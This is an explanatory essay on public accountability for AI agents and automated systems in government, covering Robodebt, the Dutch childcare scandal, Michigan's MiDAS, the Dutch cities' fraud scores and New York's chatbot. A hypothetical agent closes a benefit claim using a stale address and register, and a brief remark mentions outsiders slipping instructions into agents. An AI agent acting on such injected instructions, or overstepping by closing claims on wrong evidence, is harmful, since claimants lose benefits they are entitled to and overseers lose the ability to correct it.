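# Public Accountability for AI Agents in Government Services and Legal Decisions

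## What does it mean for a government to answer for what an AI agent does?

Public agencies make very large numbers of decisions about individual people, such as whether a family receives help with its rent, how much tax a shop owes, and whether to renew a passport or a licence. Computers have done part of this work for decades. AI agents, which are newer, are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps and act through tools, for instance by searching records, writing to people or changing a file. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) says such systems began to emerge in 2023. By late 2026, several governments either used them or had announced that they would.

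When an official refuses a person's claim, the person can ask why, and can go to a court or an ombudsman if the reason is bad. When an AI agent has gathered the evidence, chosen what to put in the file and sent the letters, it is less clear whom to ask. Large organisations have always been hard to question, so part of this difficulty is old, and scholars of public administration had terms for it well before AI agents existed.

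### Actors and forums

In political speech, "accountability" can mean openness, fairness, efficiency or just good government. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is an official or organisation that has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct. The forum is a person or body, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office, that can ask questions and pass judgment, after which the actor may face consequences.

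Giving an account has three stages. First, the actor tells the forum what it did and, if something went wrong, tries to justify it. In the debate that follows, the forum questions the actor and can challenge both the information and the conduct. Finally, the forum passes judgment, and consequences may follow, such as a fine, a disciplinary measure, a minister's resignation or bad publicity. Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens includes them because an actor who risks nothing is only providing information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because many ombudsmen (officials who investigate citizens' complaints) have no power to punish but still obtain redress.

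The definition excludes several things that are mistaken for accountability. Publishing the rules of a benefits system is transparency, which a forum needs, but it does not oblige anyone to answer questions. Consulting claimants before the system goes live is participation. The power to switch the system off is control, which an agency can have without explaining its use of the system to anyone.

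A public body usually faces several forums at once, each with its own standards. Courts are the legal forum. In France, officials had to appear before criminal courts over blood products contaminated with HIV. Auditors, inspectors and ombudsmen are administrative forums. In September 2026, the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported finding no testing documents for four of five AI uses at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*. The IRS agreed to the recommendations. If it had refused, the inspector general would probably have needed outside help, since Bovens writes that auditors can expose a fault but usually need a legislature or a minister to force a remedy. Professional forums consist of peers, such as the tribunal that disciplines a doctor for a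 medical error. In political accountability, civil servants answer to a minister, the minister to parliament, and members of parliament to voters.

A forum needs an actor to question, and Bovens's "problem of many hands" is that so many people contribute to a policy that outsiders cannot tell who did what. An AI agent usually adds a vendor, meaning a private company that supplies or runs the system, and software whose individual steps no official dictated. The agent itself can produce text that reads like a justification, but it is hard to treat as the actor because it holds no office and owns nothing, so it cannot be dismissed or fined. Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI 'control tower' as agents set to run government services* quoted Omar Al Olama, minister of state for AI in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), as saying in October 2026 that if a citizen comes to harm, "the responsible entity is not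 the AI agent; it's the institution" that deployed it. On that view, the institution must appear before the forum, but whether it can give an accurate account depends a good deal on the kind of system it used.

### Four kinds of system and one claim

Rystrøm and colleagues propose that two systems need separate names if their technical differences change how they affect a public value such as accountability or equal treatment. Research often fails to separate types of system in this way. In a sample of 91 much-cited papers on AI in government, 31 per cent used one type of system to motivate the work and then studied another, and 41 per cent drew conclusions broader than the system they studied could support.

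Their typology has five classes. Two of these, "glass-box" and "black-box" systems, commonly give an official a score or a classification, and differ in whether an expert can read the logic behind it. Grouping these two together leaves four kinds of system: fixed rules in software, statistical scores, language models that summarise or draft, and AI agents. Each divides the work between people and machines differently, which is easiest to see in a single case.

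Suppose Ruth Hallam applies for housing benefit, which her city pays to households with an income below 1,800 a month. She earns 1,500. In March her brother lent her 400 to repair her car, and the deposit shows on her bank statement. Loans are not income under the city's regulations, so she should receive the benefit.

If the city uses fixed rules, programmers have written each rule into code, as they did for Florida's ACCESS system for public benefits. Here they wrote one that counts every deposit as income. Hallam enters her figures, the software adds 400 to 1,500, compares 1,900 with the limit and sends a refusal. She gathered the evidence herself. The programmers, and the officials who instructed them, made the only real judgment, months earlier and for all claimants at once, and the software then acted. This is an automated decision, one that takes effect without a person having considered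 the individual case. It is wrong, but an auditor can find the fault, because it sits in an identifiable line of code. (Rystrøm and colleagues add a caution: thousands of intersecting rules can exceed what any human reader can follow.)

A statistical score comes from a model that derives its rules from past records. The child-welfare office of Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses one that rates a family's risk of abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. Experts can inspect the weight this model gives to each factor, whereas they could only test a deep neural network's behaviour from outside. Hallam's city uses a model to estimate how likely a claimant is to have understated her income. Hallam scores 82 out of 100 because her deposits are irregular, as they were in many past cases of overpayment. On seeing the score, a caseworker holds back her payment and asks for six months of statements. This is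 an AI-assisted decision, because the caseworker gathers the evidence, judges and formally makes the decision on the basis of a system's output. Yet the caseworker is investigating Hallam rather than her neighbour because of the score, and may be unable to explain it.

Language models generate text, and an outside company has usually trained them on very broad material before a public body adapts them to its own work. Hallam sends the city forty pages of statements with a letter about the loan. The model produces a half-page summary and a draft refusal. The summary lists an undeclared deposit of 400 but omits the letter. An official reads the summary, finds it clear and signs. Hallam again supplied the evidence, but the model selected what the official saw, and the official judged and acted on that selection. Human review, the examination of an AI system's output by a person with the power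 to change it, took place only formally. It would have helped Hallam only if the official had opened the forty pages. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other available evidence, makes that less likely.

An agent is usually a language model with access to tools, running in a loop: it takes a step, checks the result and chooses the next step. The city instructs its agent to prepare Hallam's claim for decision. The agent retrieves her payroll record and bank data. It checks the address register, which still lists her adult son although he moved out in January, and adds his wages to the household's income. It emails Hallam at an address she no longer uses, asking for proof about the 400 within seven days. After a week without a reply, it marks the claim as incomplete and passes it to an official with a recommendation to close it, or closes it itself if the city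 has given it permission. Before any official looks at the file, the agent has gathered the evidence, made most of the judgments and acted several times.

### What agents add

Hallam lost her claim because the agent selected a register, an address and a deadline, and treated silence as a failure to cooperate. Nobody would call any of these choices the decision. Administrative law in most democracies requires an agency to give reasons for a consequential decision, but an official could give good reasons for closing an incomplete file without addressing the choices that caused the problem. Rystrøm and colleagues describe the change as one from single decisions to "process-level action", and conclude that checking outputs afterwards is no longer enough. Agencies would need to monitor agents while they run and be able to intervene.

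An AI agent's behaviour also varies from one run to the next. Brian Peltier, chief AI officer of the US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays retirement and disability benefits, said in June 2026 that agentic AI is "nondeterministic" and can do unexpected things, the trade publication MeriTalk reported. He recommended testing constantly from the start and sampling live cases, partly to catch outsiders trying to slip their own instructions into the system. Because of this variability, a forum can establish what an agent did only from a record made at the time. An auditor who runs Hallam's claim through the agent again in June may see it choose the right address and learn little about what happened in March.

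Human caseworkers vary too, and two of them might well treat the same loan differently. A tribunal can question a caseworker, though, and weigh the answers against what it knows of people. It can also question an agent, but Rystrøm and colleagues warn that a language model's explanation may not reflect the real basis of its output. An agent's work is easier to record, because software can log every search and message, while few officials keep notes that detailed. A city that kept such a log and let Hallam's representative read it could account for her case better than many offices do today.

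The remaining difference is scale. A caseworker who misreads loans harms the people in one caseload. An agent that handles 100,000 claims and mishandles one in a hundred harms 1,000 households, perhaps before the first appeal has a hearing date. Fixed rules can also do damage on this scale, but they repeat the same error, so correcting the rule corrects every case. An agent's 1,000 errors may each have a different cause.

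Claimants can use AI agents too. According to MeriTalk, Amy Gleason, administrator of the US DOGE Service, a federal technology office, said in November 2026 that she had spent months trying to recover wrongly withheld taxes from the District of Columbia. An AI agent then found that the city was waiting for a utility bill, obtained the bill, uploaded it and followed up by phone. She had not yet confirmed that the refund would arrive. Such agents could do a lot for people who give up on forms. They could also send government offices far more requests than those offices can process, a risk that Rystrøm and colleagues raise. Gleason also raised the problem that a person who gives an agent her login authorizes it to do everything she can do on the site, even if she wanted help with only one task.

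### How far governments had gone by late 2026

The UAE has promised far more than the United States. In April 2026 its cabinet announced that AI agents would deliver half of government services within two years. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, said that AI would become an "executive partner" and that the state would measure performance partly by speed of adoption, according to The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI in two years*.

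The wording of the target has since changed. In May an official notice, Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026), described models "capable of executing tasks and making decisions independently". According to the state news agency's report, WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge Agent 'Mira'* (2026), the strategy that the cabinet approved on 25 November aims for models "supported by Agentic AI" across half of operations, services and procedures. A service in which an agent drafts and an official decides would meet the November wording but not the May wording. Anyone who checks in 2028 whether the UAE met its target will need to know which wording applies.

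The federal government has deployed more modest agents so far. Its first four, launched in May, help procurement teams, verify data in tax audits, find information for "customer happiness" staff and manage IT services, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat on UAE Government's Agentic AI project*. Only the tax agent comes close to making a decision about someone outside the government. Mira, an assistant through which the public will deal with federal bodies, is due in March 2027. It will start with work permits, passports, health care and education, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026).

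Individual emirates have gone further than the federation. WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) reports that in July Ajman completed the country's first trade licence renewal by agentic AI. The system notifies the business before the licence expires, arranges the renewal of its tenancy contract with the municipality if necessary, and completes the transaction. Abu Dhabi's service platform, TAMM, renews certain licences and medical appointments without waiting for a request. WAM also says that TAMM processes 95 per cent of requests "using AI", which could mean anything from sorting a message to granting a licence. The clear examples are all renewals, which are expected to be approved, so they are weak evidence of how an agent would handle a claim like Hallam's, where the facts are disputed and the claim may be refused.

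Al Olama has said that the government mapped its services and found it could tolerate some AI in about 70 per cent of them, but that the risk of a mistake was too high in the other 30 per cent. He told a panel covered by Gulf News that any case in which an agent would affect a person's livelihood is "a red line". Work permits seem to cross that line, unless Mira only collects the application and an official decides it. The cabinet's announcement does not make clear who decides.

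Every federal AI agent must also connect to what Al Olama calls a control tower, which logs the agent's actions and reasoning for continuous audit by people and other AI systems. The log provides the information that Bovens's first stage requires. The later stages, debate and consequences, also require a body with the right to read the log, question the ministry about it and act on the answer. Al Olama presented the tower as a way for the government to understand its own agents, which is closer to control than to accountability.

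In the United States, officials have been more cautious about what agents may do. The IRS began using Agentforce, an agent product from the software company Salesforce, in November 2025. Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* lists the Office of Chief Counsel, the Taxpayer Advocate and the Office of Appeals as the offices using it. The agents do tasks such as searching and summarising case files, and a Salesforce executive said that they may not make final decisions or pay out money. Despite the product's name, this is mostly the language-model stage of Hallam's claim. Even so, people turn to the Taxpayer Advocate and Appeals when they think the IRS has treated them wrongly, so a summary that left out the decisive letter would harm the review itself. The IRS has since begun a pilot that is closer to a true agent. FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*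 reports that the tool is meant to "build a case" on possible fraud for an employee to decide.

The gap between what officials say about agents and what the agency uses is wider at the SSA. Peltier said in June 2026 that agentic AI was ready to support agency missions. FedScoop's *SSA seeks direction for new enterprise AI strategy* reports that in August the agency was still asking the public for advice on an AI strategy that would cover agents, and that its inventory of AI uses listed only one agentic tool, which helps programmers write code and had not yet been deployed. SSA's front-line staff do use a chatbot every day that searches the agency's policy documents and links each answer to the underlying text. A claimant's representative could follow that link too if the official passed it on, so the chatbot may serve accountability rather well.

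America.gov has had the most publicity. President Trump launched it on 29 September 2026 as a single entrance to federal services. Its chatbot, which runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok and draws on about 29,000 government websites, answers questions and directs people to the right site. The ability to complete transactions on the platform itself was planned for later, according to FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together*. An executive order requires agencies to connect online services that reach more than 100,000 users a year, with exemptions for tax filing and sensitive national-security services, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Launches America.gov Federal Services Portal* (2026). Online passport applications were to begin in December 2026 and reach most Americans by the end of 2027.

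FedScoop's *Next up for America.gov?* describes an interview in which Mary Bati, an official of the design office behind the site, stressed that it is a "doorway" and does not adjudicate passports. That is a good answer for the passport decision itself, because the State Department still makes it. It is a weaker answer for the guidance people get from the site. If a chatbot sends an eligible person to the wrong programme, or leaves her believing that she does not qualify, she has nothing to appeal because no one has formally refused her.

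As officials describe them, none of these federal systems yet lets an agent refuse a person a benefit on its own, but the announced plans point towards more authority for agents. Three effects will determine whether governments can still answer for the results. One of them, dependence, is already visible. The IRS brought in its agents in a year when its workforce fell from 100,000 to about 75,000. In the UAE, 17 outside partners have joined FedAI, the country's common platform for building and running agents, according to The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026). An agency that no longer has the people to assess a claim by hand cannot easily switch its agent off, even if it has the formal power to do so.

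Political accountability suffers if a minister needs a vendor's help to find out what the department's agents did or to change it, because civil servants answer to voters through the minister. The third effect is on the person whose benefit, care, liberty or property is at stake. To contest a decision is to challenge it before someone with the power to change it. Hallam can contest the closing of her claim only if she learns that the agent counted her son's wages and wrote to an out-of-date address, but the only reason given in her letter may be that her file was incomplete.

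## What happened when welfare agencies and cities automated decisions?

Ruth Hallam is an invented claimant, but most of what went wrong with her claim has happened to real people. Welfare agencies have sent letters to addresses that people had left years earlier, then treated the lack of a reply as evidence against them. The systems they used were much simpler than an AI agent. Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's unemployment system ran mainly on fixed rules. The Dutch tax authority combined a harsh rule with a statistical score, and New York City published a language model that answered questions about the law.

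### How Robodebt turned an average into a debt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme the Australian government used between 2015 and 2019 to try to recover welfare benefits it believed it had overpaid. Former judge Catherine Holmes led a public inquiry into it, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). The inquiry's overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how the scheme worked.

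Under Australian law, a person's benefit each fortnight depended on what they earned in that fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, compared the earnings people had declared with the totals their employers had reported to the tax office. Where the two differed, it told the person to go online and explain. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed that the employer's total was right, software spread the total evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole financial year. Where the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid, the department recorded a debt.

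A warehouse worker might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lose his job and receive a benefit of A$600 a fortnight for the next 13, with no earnings. In this simplified example, a recipient can earn A$200 a fortnight before losing 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. The tax office has only his total earnings for the year, A$26,000, which average A$1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights.

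| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Real income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | none | A$600 |
| Benefit due if the average were true | none | A$200 |
| False overpayment | none | A$400 |

Thirteen false overpayments of A$400 add up to a debt of A$5,200, and the scheme's 10 per cent penalty raises it to A$5,720, although the worker declared his income correctly throughout and owes nothing.

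Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight of the year. Employers did not have to report dates more precise than the financial year. If this employer had reported the exact dates of the job, the software would have correctly spread the A$26,000 over 13 fortnights instead of 26. People on benefits are unusually likely to have uneven earnings. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, noted in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were particularly exposed because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

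For years before Robodebt, the department had compared its records with the tax office's without much trouble. Each year it selected about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies. A compliance officer then read each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to provide detailed pay information. Officers used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement. Under Robodebt, the department planned to review 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, and the expected savings depended on removing most of the officers. By late 2016 it was sending 20,000 notices a week, about as many as the files it had once reviewed in a year.

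Recipients now had to do the officers' work of showing what they had earned, up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed. The department also left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters to make people respond online. Letters to former recipients went to whatever address was on file. Only about 40 per cent of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, so officials had good reason to expect that most debts would rest on averaging alone. By 27 January 2017, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system, 99,404 people, had debts based on averaged earnings. The debt notices did not explain how the debts were calculated.

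### Why it took four years to stop

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way the department assessed income would not change.

The public learned of the errors in December 2016 and January 2017, when newspapers and social media carried many stories of people whose debts were demonstrably wrong. Some had first heard of their debt from a debt collector. Several institutions of the kind Bovens's definition of accountability calls a forum could have stopped the scheme then, but they all failed to, in different ways.

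The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation in early 2017. Officials gave him a new legal opinion in favour of income averaging, which cited no legislation or case law. They produced the contrary advice from 2014 only when he pressed them, and gave an untrue explanation of why it no longer applied. His report in April concluded that the system raised accurate debts based on the information available, and ministers quoted it for two years as proof that the scheme was lawful. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to benefit decisions, set aside a number of debts because an average could not prove a debt. The department corrected those debts but kept averaging everyone else's income. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so recipients could not learn that others had won. In August 2018 a private law firm delivered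 a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, but nobody had it finalised or acted on it.

Two Federal Court cases ended the practice. In the first, *Masterton*, the department recalculated the applicant's debt as zero in the hope of avoiding a ruling. It also asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who replied in September 2019 that averaged earnings could not establish a debt without further evidence. The department then settled the second case, *Amato*, and accepted a court declaration to the same effect. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged earnings. In 2020 it agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people, and the debts it refunded or cancelled totalled A$1.751 billion.

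Estimates of how many people the Robodebt scheme harmed differ because they measure different things. *Accountability and justice*, a paper that argued for a Royal Commission, estimated that the scheme raised debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for repayment. The government that set up the Commission spoke of more than 500,000 victims in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. These figures do not measure the worst harm. The Commission's overview records families receiving debt notices at Christmas and press reports of a young man's suicide, and it calls the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

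### Who answered for Robodebt

In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a first robodebt class-action settlement of A$112 million, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. That agreement came before the Royal Commission had shown what officials knew, and the victims' lawyers later appealed against it. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that on 23 June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of about A$3,800 each. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments were to go out between October 2026 and March 2027. People who asked for an individual assessment would wait until at least mid-2028, about twelve years after the first wave of false debts in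 2016.

SBS News puts the government's total cost at more than A$2.4 billion. The figure seems to combine the refunded and cancelled debts with the two settlements, so most of it is money the government never had a right to. But Cabinet had approved the 2015 package expecting it to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

The consequences for individual officials have been much lighter. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees standards in the civil service, announced that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct 97 times. Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, who had each headed the Department of Human Services, accounted for 25 of the breaches. The Commission found that Campbell had failed to ensure that the department sought legal advice, and that Leon had misrepresented the department's legal position to the Ombudsman. It could not sanction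 them because both had left their posts, but for five years they must disclose the finding, if asked, when they seek federal public service work. The inquiry recommended reprimands, fines and demotions for the four officials who were still public servants, one of whom retired before the sanction took effect.

On 11 March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) published the conclusions of its investigation into six people referred to it by the Royal Commission (NACC media release, 2026). It found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled colleagues in another department while they prepared the Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Neither case went to prosecutors because the key admissions came from NACC's own investigation and a criminal court could not have used them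 (NACC, *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*). NACC cleared Scott Morrison, who had agreed to develop the scheme when he was social services minister and later became prime minister. It attributed his failure to see that the advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments (SBS News, *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*).

Australia eventually did well on two of Bovens's three stages, information and debate. The Royal Commission heard 115 witnesses and obtained over 958,000 documents. The consequences, his third stage, came late and fell mainly on the taxpayer. The software did not prevent the inquiries from tracing failures to particular officials. Campbell, for example, caused averaging to resume in August 2017 when she knew, or ought to have known, that the debts might be wrong.

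### Australia since the inquiry

The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations, two of which dealt directly with automation. One was that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, with published business rules and a clear path to review. The other was that it consider giving a body the power to audit such systems. By November 2026 the government had consulted the public on a framework but had not said when it would produce a draft, according to Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill in September, and the lower house was still considering it.

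Since November 2025, another government algorithm has determined how much support older Australians receive at home. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers, and the software then sets the level of funding and the priority. The law does not let the assessor change the result, even if it looks clinically wrong. Dubbo Photo News' *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that in October 2026 the Ombudsman found the department's handling of the system unreasonable and said the department might still not understand the legal framework it had created. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* points out that his inquiry did not test whether the algorithm's results are clinically sound. The number of people given too little funding or too low a priority is therefore unknown. The government has promised an independent review in the first half of 2027.

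Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, reported on 20 October that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations would also resume some of its most severe automated welfare penalties the following week. The department had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of a faulty IT system and failures to apply social security policy correctly. It said it was putting IT changes and better training in place, but welfare advocates said it had not shown how it had dealt with unlawful decisions.

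### The Netherlands: a harsh rule and a risk score

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal did more political damage than Robodebt, although software played a smaller part in it. Dutch parents receive a childcare allowance and pay part of the cost themselves. For years, the tax authority took back the whole year's allowance from parents who could not prove they had paid their full share. A parent who had received €9,000 but could not document a €300 payment had to repay the full €9,000. Officials often treated such gaps as fraud and then refused the parent an ordinary repayment plan, and families lost homes and jobs.

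People devised and enforced that rule, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019. The software helped them decide which families to investigate. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand, but according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they received no information about why the model had chosen a case. Families without Dutch nationality were thus more likely to be investigated, and under the all-or-nothing rule, a missing receipt could then ruin them financially. Other families came under suspicion without the model, when investigators stopped the allowances of all parents who used a particular childcare agency.

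The parents' lawyers, the National Ombudsman, a few members of parliament and reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws uncovered the affair over several years. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021. The prime minister's party again won the most seats in the March election, and he led the next government. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory processing, but prosecutors declined to open a criminal case. The government first counted about 26,000 affected parents. By 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 and was still compensating them.

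### Michigan: software that found fraud by itself

Software caused far more of the harm in Michigan. In October 2013, the state's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which looked for discrepancies between claimants' statements and employers' records. One of its methods spread a worker's earnings over a whole quarter, including weeks in which the person had not worked. Robodebt made the same error over a longer period. When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a short questionnaire. A claimant who did not answer within about ten days could receive a finding of fraud without any official looking at the case. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using when their benefits ended. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, with interest, and the state collected it from wages and tax refunds.

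After lawsuits and complaints, the agency stopped the fully automated findings in 2015 and reviewed its old cases. Of the 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made alone, 93 per cent were wrong, as were 44 per cent of another 31,206 in which staff had some part. That makes roughly 34,600 false accusations of fraud. The cases that reached staff may have differed from the rest, so comparing the two rates is not a clean test of human review. The rates do suggest that staff caught many errors but still approved a very large number.

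The agency's director moved to another post in January 2017. The state refunded about $21 million. For years it argued that its victims could not sue it for damages. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could, and the state then agreed to pay $20 million. Some claimants had gone bankrupt in the meantime.

### Rotterdam and Amsterdam: can a fraud score be fair?

Both Dutch cities wanted to know which welfare cases to investigate. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a statistical model first built by the consultancy Accenture. The model scored about 30,000 recipients a year using 315 inputs, including age, gender, command of Dutch and caseworkers' comments on matters such as appearance. The city had trained it on 12,707 earlier investigations, so the training data reflected people's past choices about whom to investigate.

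Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021 after the city's own audit office had warned of bias. The city was unusually open and later gave journalists the model and its training data. For *Inside the Suspicion Machine*, Constantaras, Geiger, Braun and colleagues (2023) ran the model on invented people, changing one trait at a time, and found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch raised the score. The model was also only modestly better than chance at finding people who had broken the rules, so it offered the city little benefit to justify the unfairness.

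Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) followed the attempt in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*. The city's model, Smart Check, was meant to screen new welfare applications and flag those that deserved investigation. It used only 15 inputs, such as previous benefit claims, assets and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality, age and postal code. The developers chose a type of model whose logic experts can read, trained it on about 3,400 past investigations and brought in outside reviewers.

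The developers then measured how often Smart Check wrongly flagged applications from different groups, meaning applications in which an investigator would find nothing wrong. It wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch nationals. Nationality was not an input, but other inputs evidently carried some of the same information. The developers corrected for this by reweighting, which gives some past cases more weight in training and others less. On the historical data, the gap between the groups nearly disappeared.

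In 2023 the city ran Smart Check for three months on about 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more applications than caseworkers did, but was no better at finding those with real problems. One likely reason is that the training records came from people already on welfare whom the city had chosen to investigate, while the pilot covered everyone who applied, so a correction fitted to the first group may not have held for the second. Because a pilot of this size leaves few wrongly flagged people in each group, I am unsure whether the reversed bias would have lasted. It is clearer that the pilot failed to reduce the number of investigations, which was the project's goal.

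Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates that advises the city, had opposed Smart Check before the pilot began. Its members objected that the city was starting from suspicion of people who needed help, and that wrongly flagging every group at the same rate would not fix this. The developers had no technical reply, because removing bias from the model would not change its purpose. A defender of the project could say that Amsterdam investigates applicants anyway, and that nobody measures caseworkers' prejudices. I think that is a fair argument for testing the model, and it would have justified adopting the model if it had done better than the caseworkers.

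It had not, and the alderman responsible for welfare, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project after the city had spent about €500,000. This was cheap compared with the other cases because the city found the fault within three months, before the model had become part of normal work, and had little reason to defend a system it had promised to drop if the results were bad.

### New York's chatbot

In October 2023, New York City added a chatbot to MyCity, its website for public services, to help business owners understand local rules. The chatbot used a language model supplied by Microsoft. Five months later, *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (Lecher, 2024) reported that it had told users that employers could take a share of workers' tips, landlords could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, and shops could refuse cash, all of which are illegal in the city.

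The mayor at the time, Eric Adams, kept the chatbot online as a pilot, with stronger warnings that its answers might be wrong. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and said he would shut it down, which would save about half a million dollars.

No one can say how many people New York's chatbot harmed. A tenant whom a landlord turned away on its advice would never have learned the reason, whereas Robodebt's victims at least received a letter. The landlord might still have been liable for following the city's guidance. Reporters who knew the law found the errors by asking the chatbot questions and checking its answers, which city staff could have done before the launch.

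### What automation does well

None of this shows that agencies should go back to paper. Software can check a complete application in seconds, which matters to someone who has no money for rent. It also applies the same rule to everyone, whereas two caseworkers may disagree. Many eligible people never apply for help because they do not know about it or cannot manage the forms. Record matching, which produced false debts, can also find these people. American states compare lists of households on food assistance with school enrolment lists, and enrol the children in free school meals without an application. In Britain, most households that qualify for the Warm Home Discount, a reduction in winter electricity bills, now receive it automatically.

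Errors in these programmes usually do less harm. The state loses a little money if a data match wrongly gives a child free lunches, whereas a match that wrongly raises a debt leaves a person who may be unable to pay having to prove that it is false. An agency could reasonably let software approve clear cases and send every refusal, penalty or demand for money to an official. A family that the match misses may still assume that it does not qualify, but this arrangement would have prevented most of the harm in Michigan, provided that the officials actually examined the cases.

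Better data can also remove an error altogether. Australian employers now report wages to the tax office each time they pay them, and the welfare agency uses these reports to fill in recipients' income statements. With a figure for each payday, the agency has much less reason to average people's wages.

### Secret systems or bad policy?

The largest of these scandals resulted mostly from policy choices rather than opaque software, although people often describe them as the work of black boxes. Robodebt divided annual income by 26, and anyone who knew this could see the problem. As a lawyer told LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, an annual figure cannot establish what happened in a particular past fortnight. The government's lawyers saw the problem before the scheme started. Dutch courts knew about the all-or-nothing rule and upheld it. Michigan chose to treat a failure to respond as fraud.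 More intelligible software would not have changed any of these policies.

Secrecy prolonged these failures, but people created most of it. Australian officials withheld legal advice, sent notices without calculations and kept averaging recipients' incomes despite tribunal rulings that other recipients could not read. Technical opacity, where even the operators cannot tell how a system produced an output, hid discrimination from the officials who acted on risk scores in Rotterdam and at the Dutch tax authority. MyCity was different because no one could predict from its design which questions it would get wrong, even though the law it misstated was public and users could see its answers.

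*Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) argues that openness alone does not help much, because transparency is meaningful only if people can understand what they learn and act on it. Publishing the Robodebt formula would have met that standard for a recipient with payslips and a lawyer, but hardly for someone with neither. Amsterdam's Participation Council understood Smart Check well enough to object before it went live, but the council could only advise. Public registers of algorithms would have the same limit unless people with the power to change the systems read them.

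### What carries over to AI agents

An AI agent could fix the central fault of Robodebt. The department saved money by no longer reading the file, contacting the person and asking the employer for details, and an agent can do much of this work cheaply for every case. In the warehouse worker's case, it could ask the employer when the job ended and find that there was no debt. Whether it does so depends on its instructions. An agency that tells its agent to close a file after seven days without an answer is using newer software to carry out Michigan's policy.

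Amsterdam's way of testing can also be used for agents, though it becomes harder. Smart Check produced a single output, whether to investigate, which the city could compare across groups. An agent may also treat people differently before making a recommendation, such as by waiting longer for some people's replies or relying on a register that is more often out of date for migrants. Testing only the final recommendations could miss both. The city would also have to compare the agent's steps across groups and run the trial on live applications, since Smart Check passed its test on old ones.

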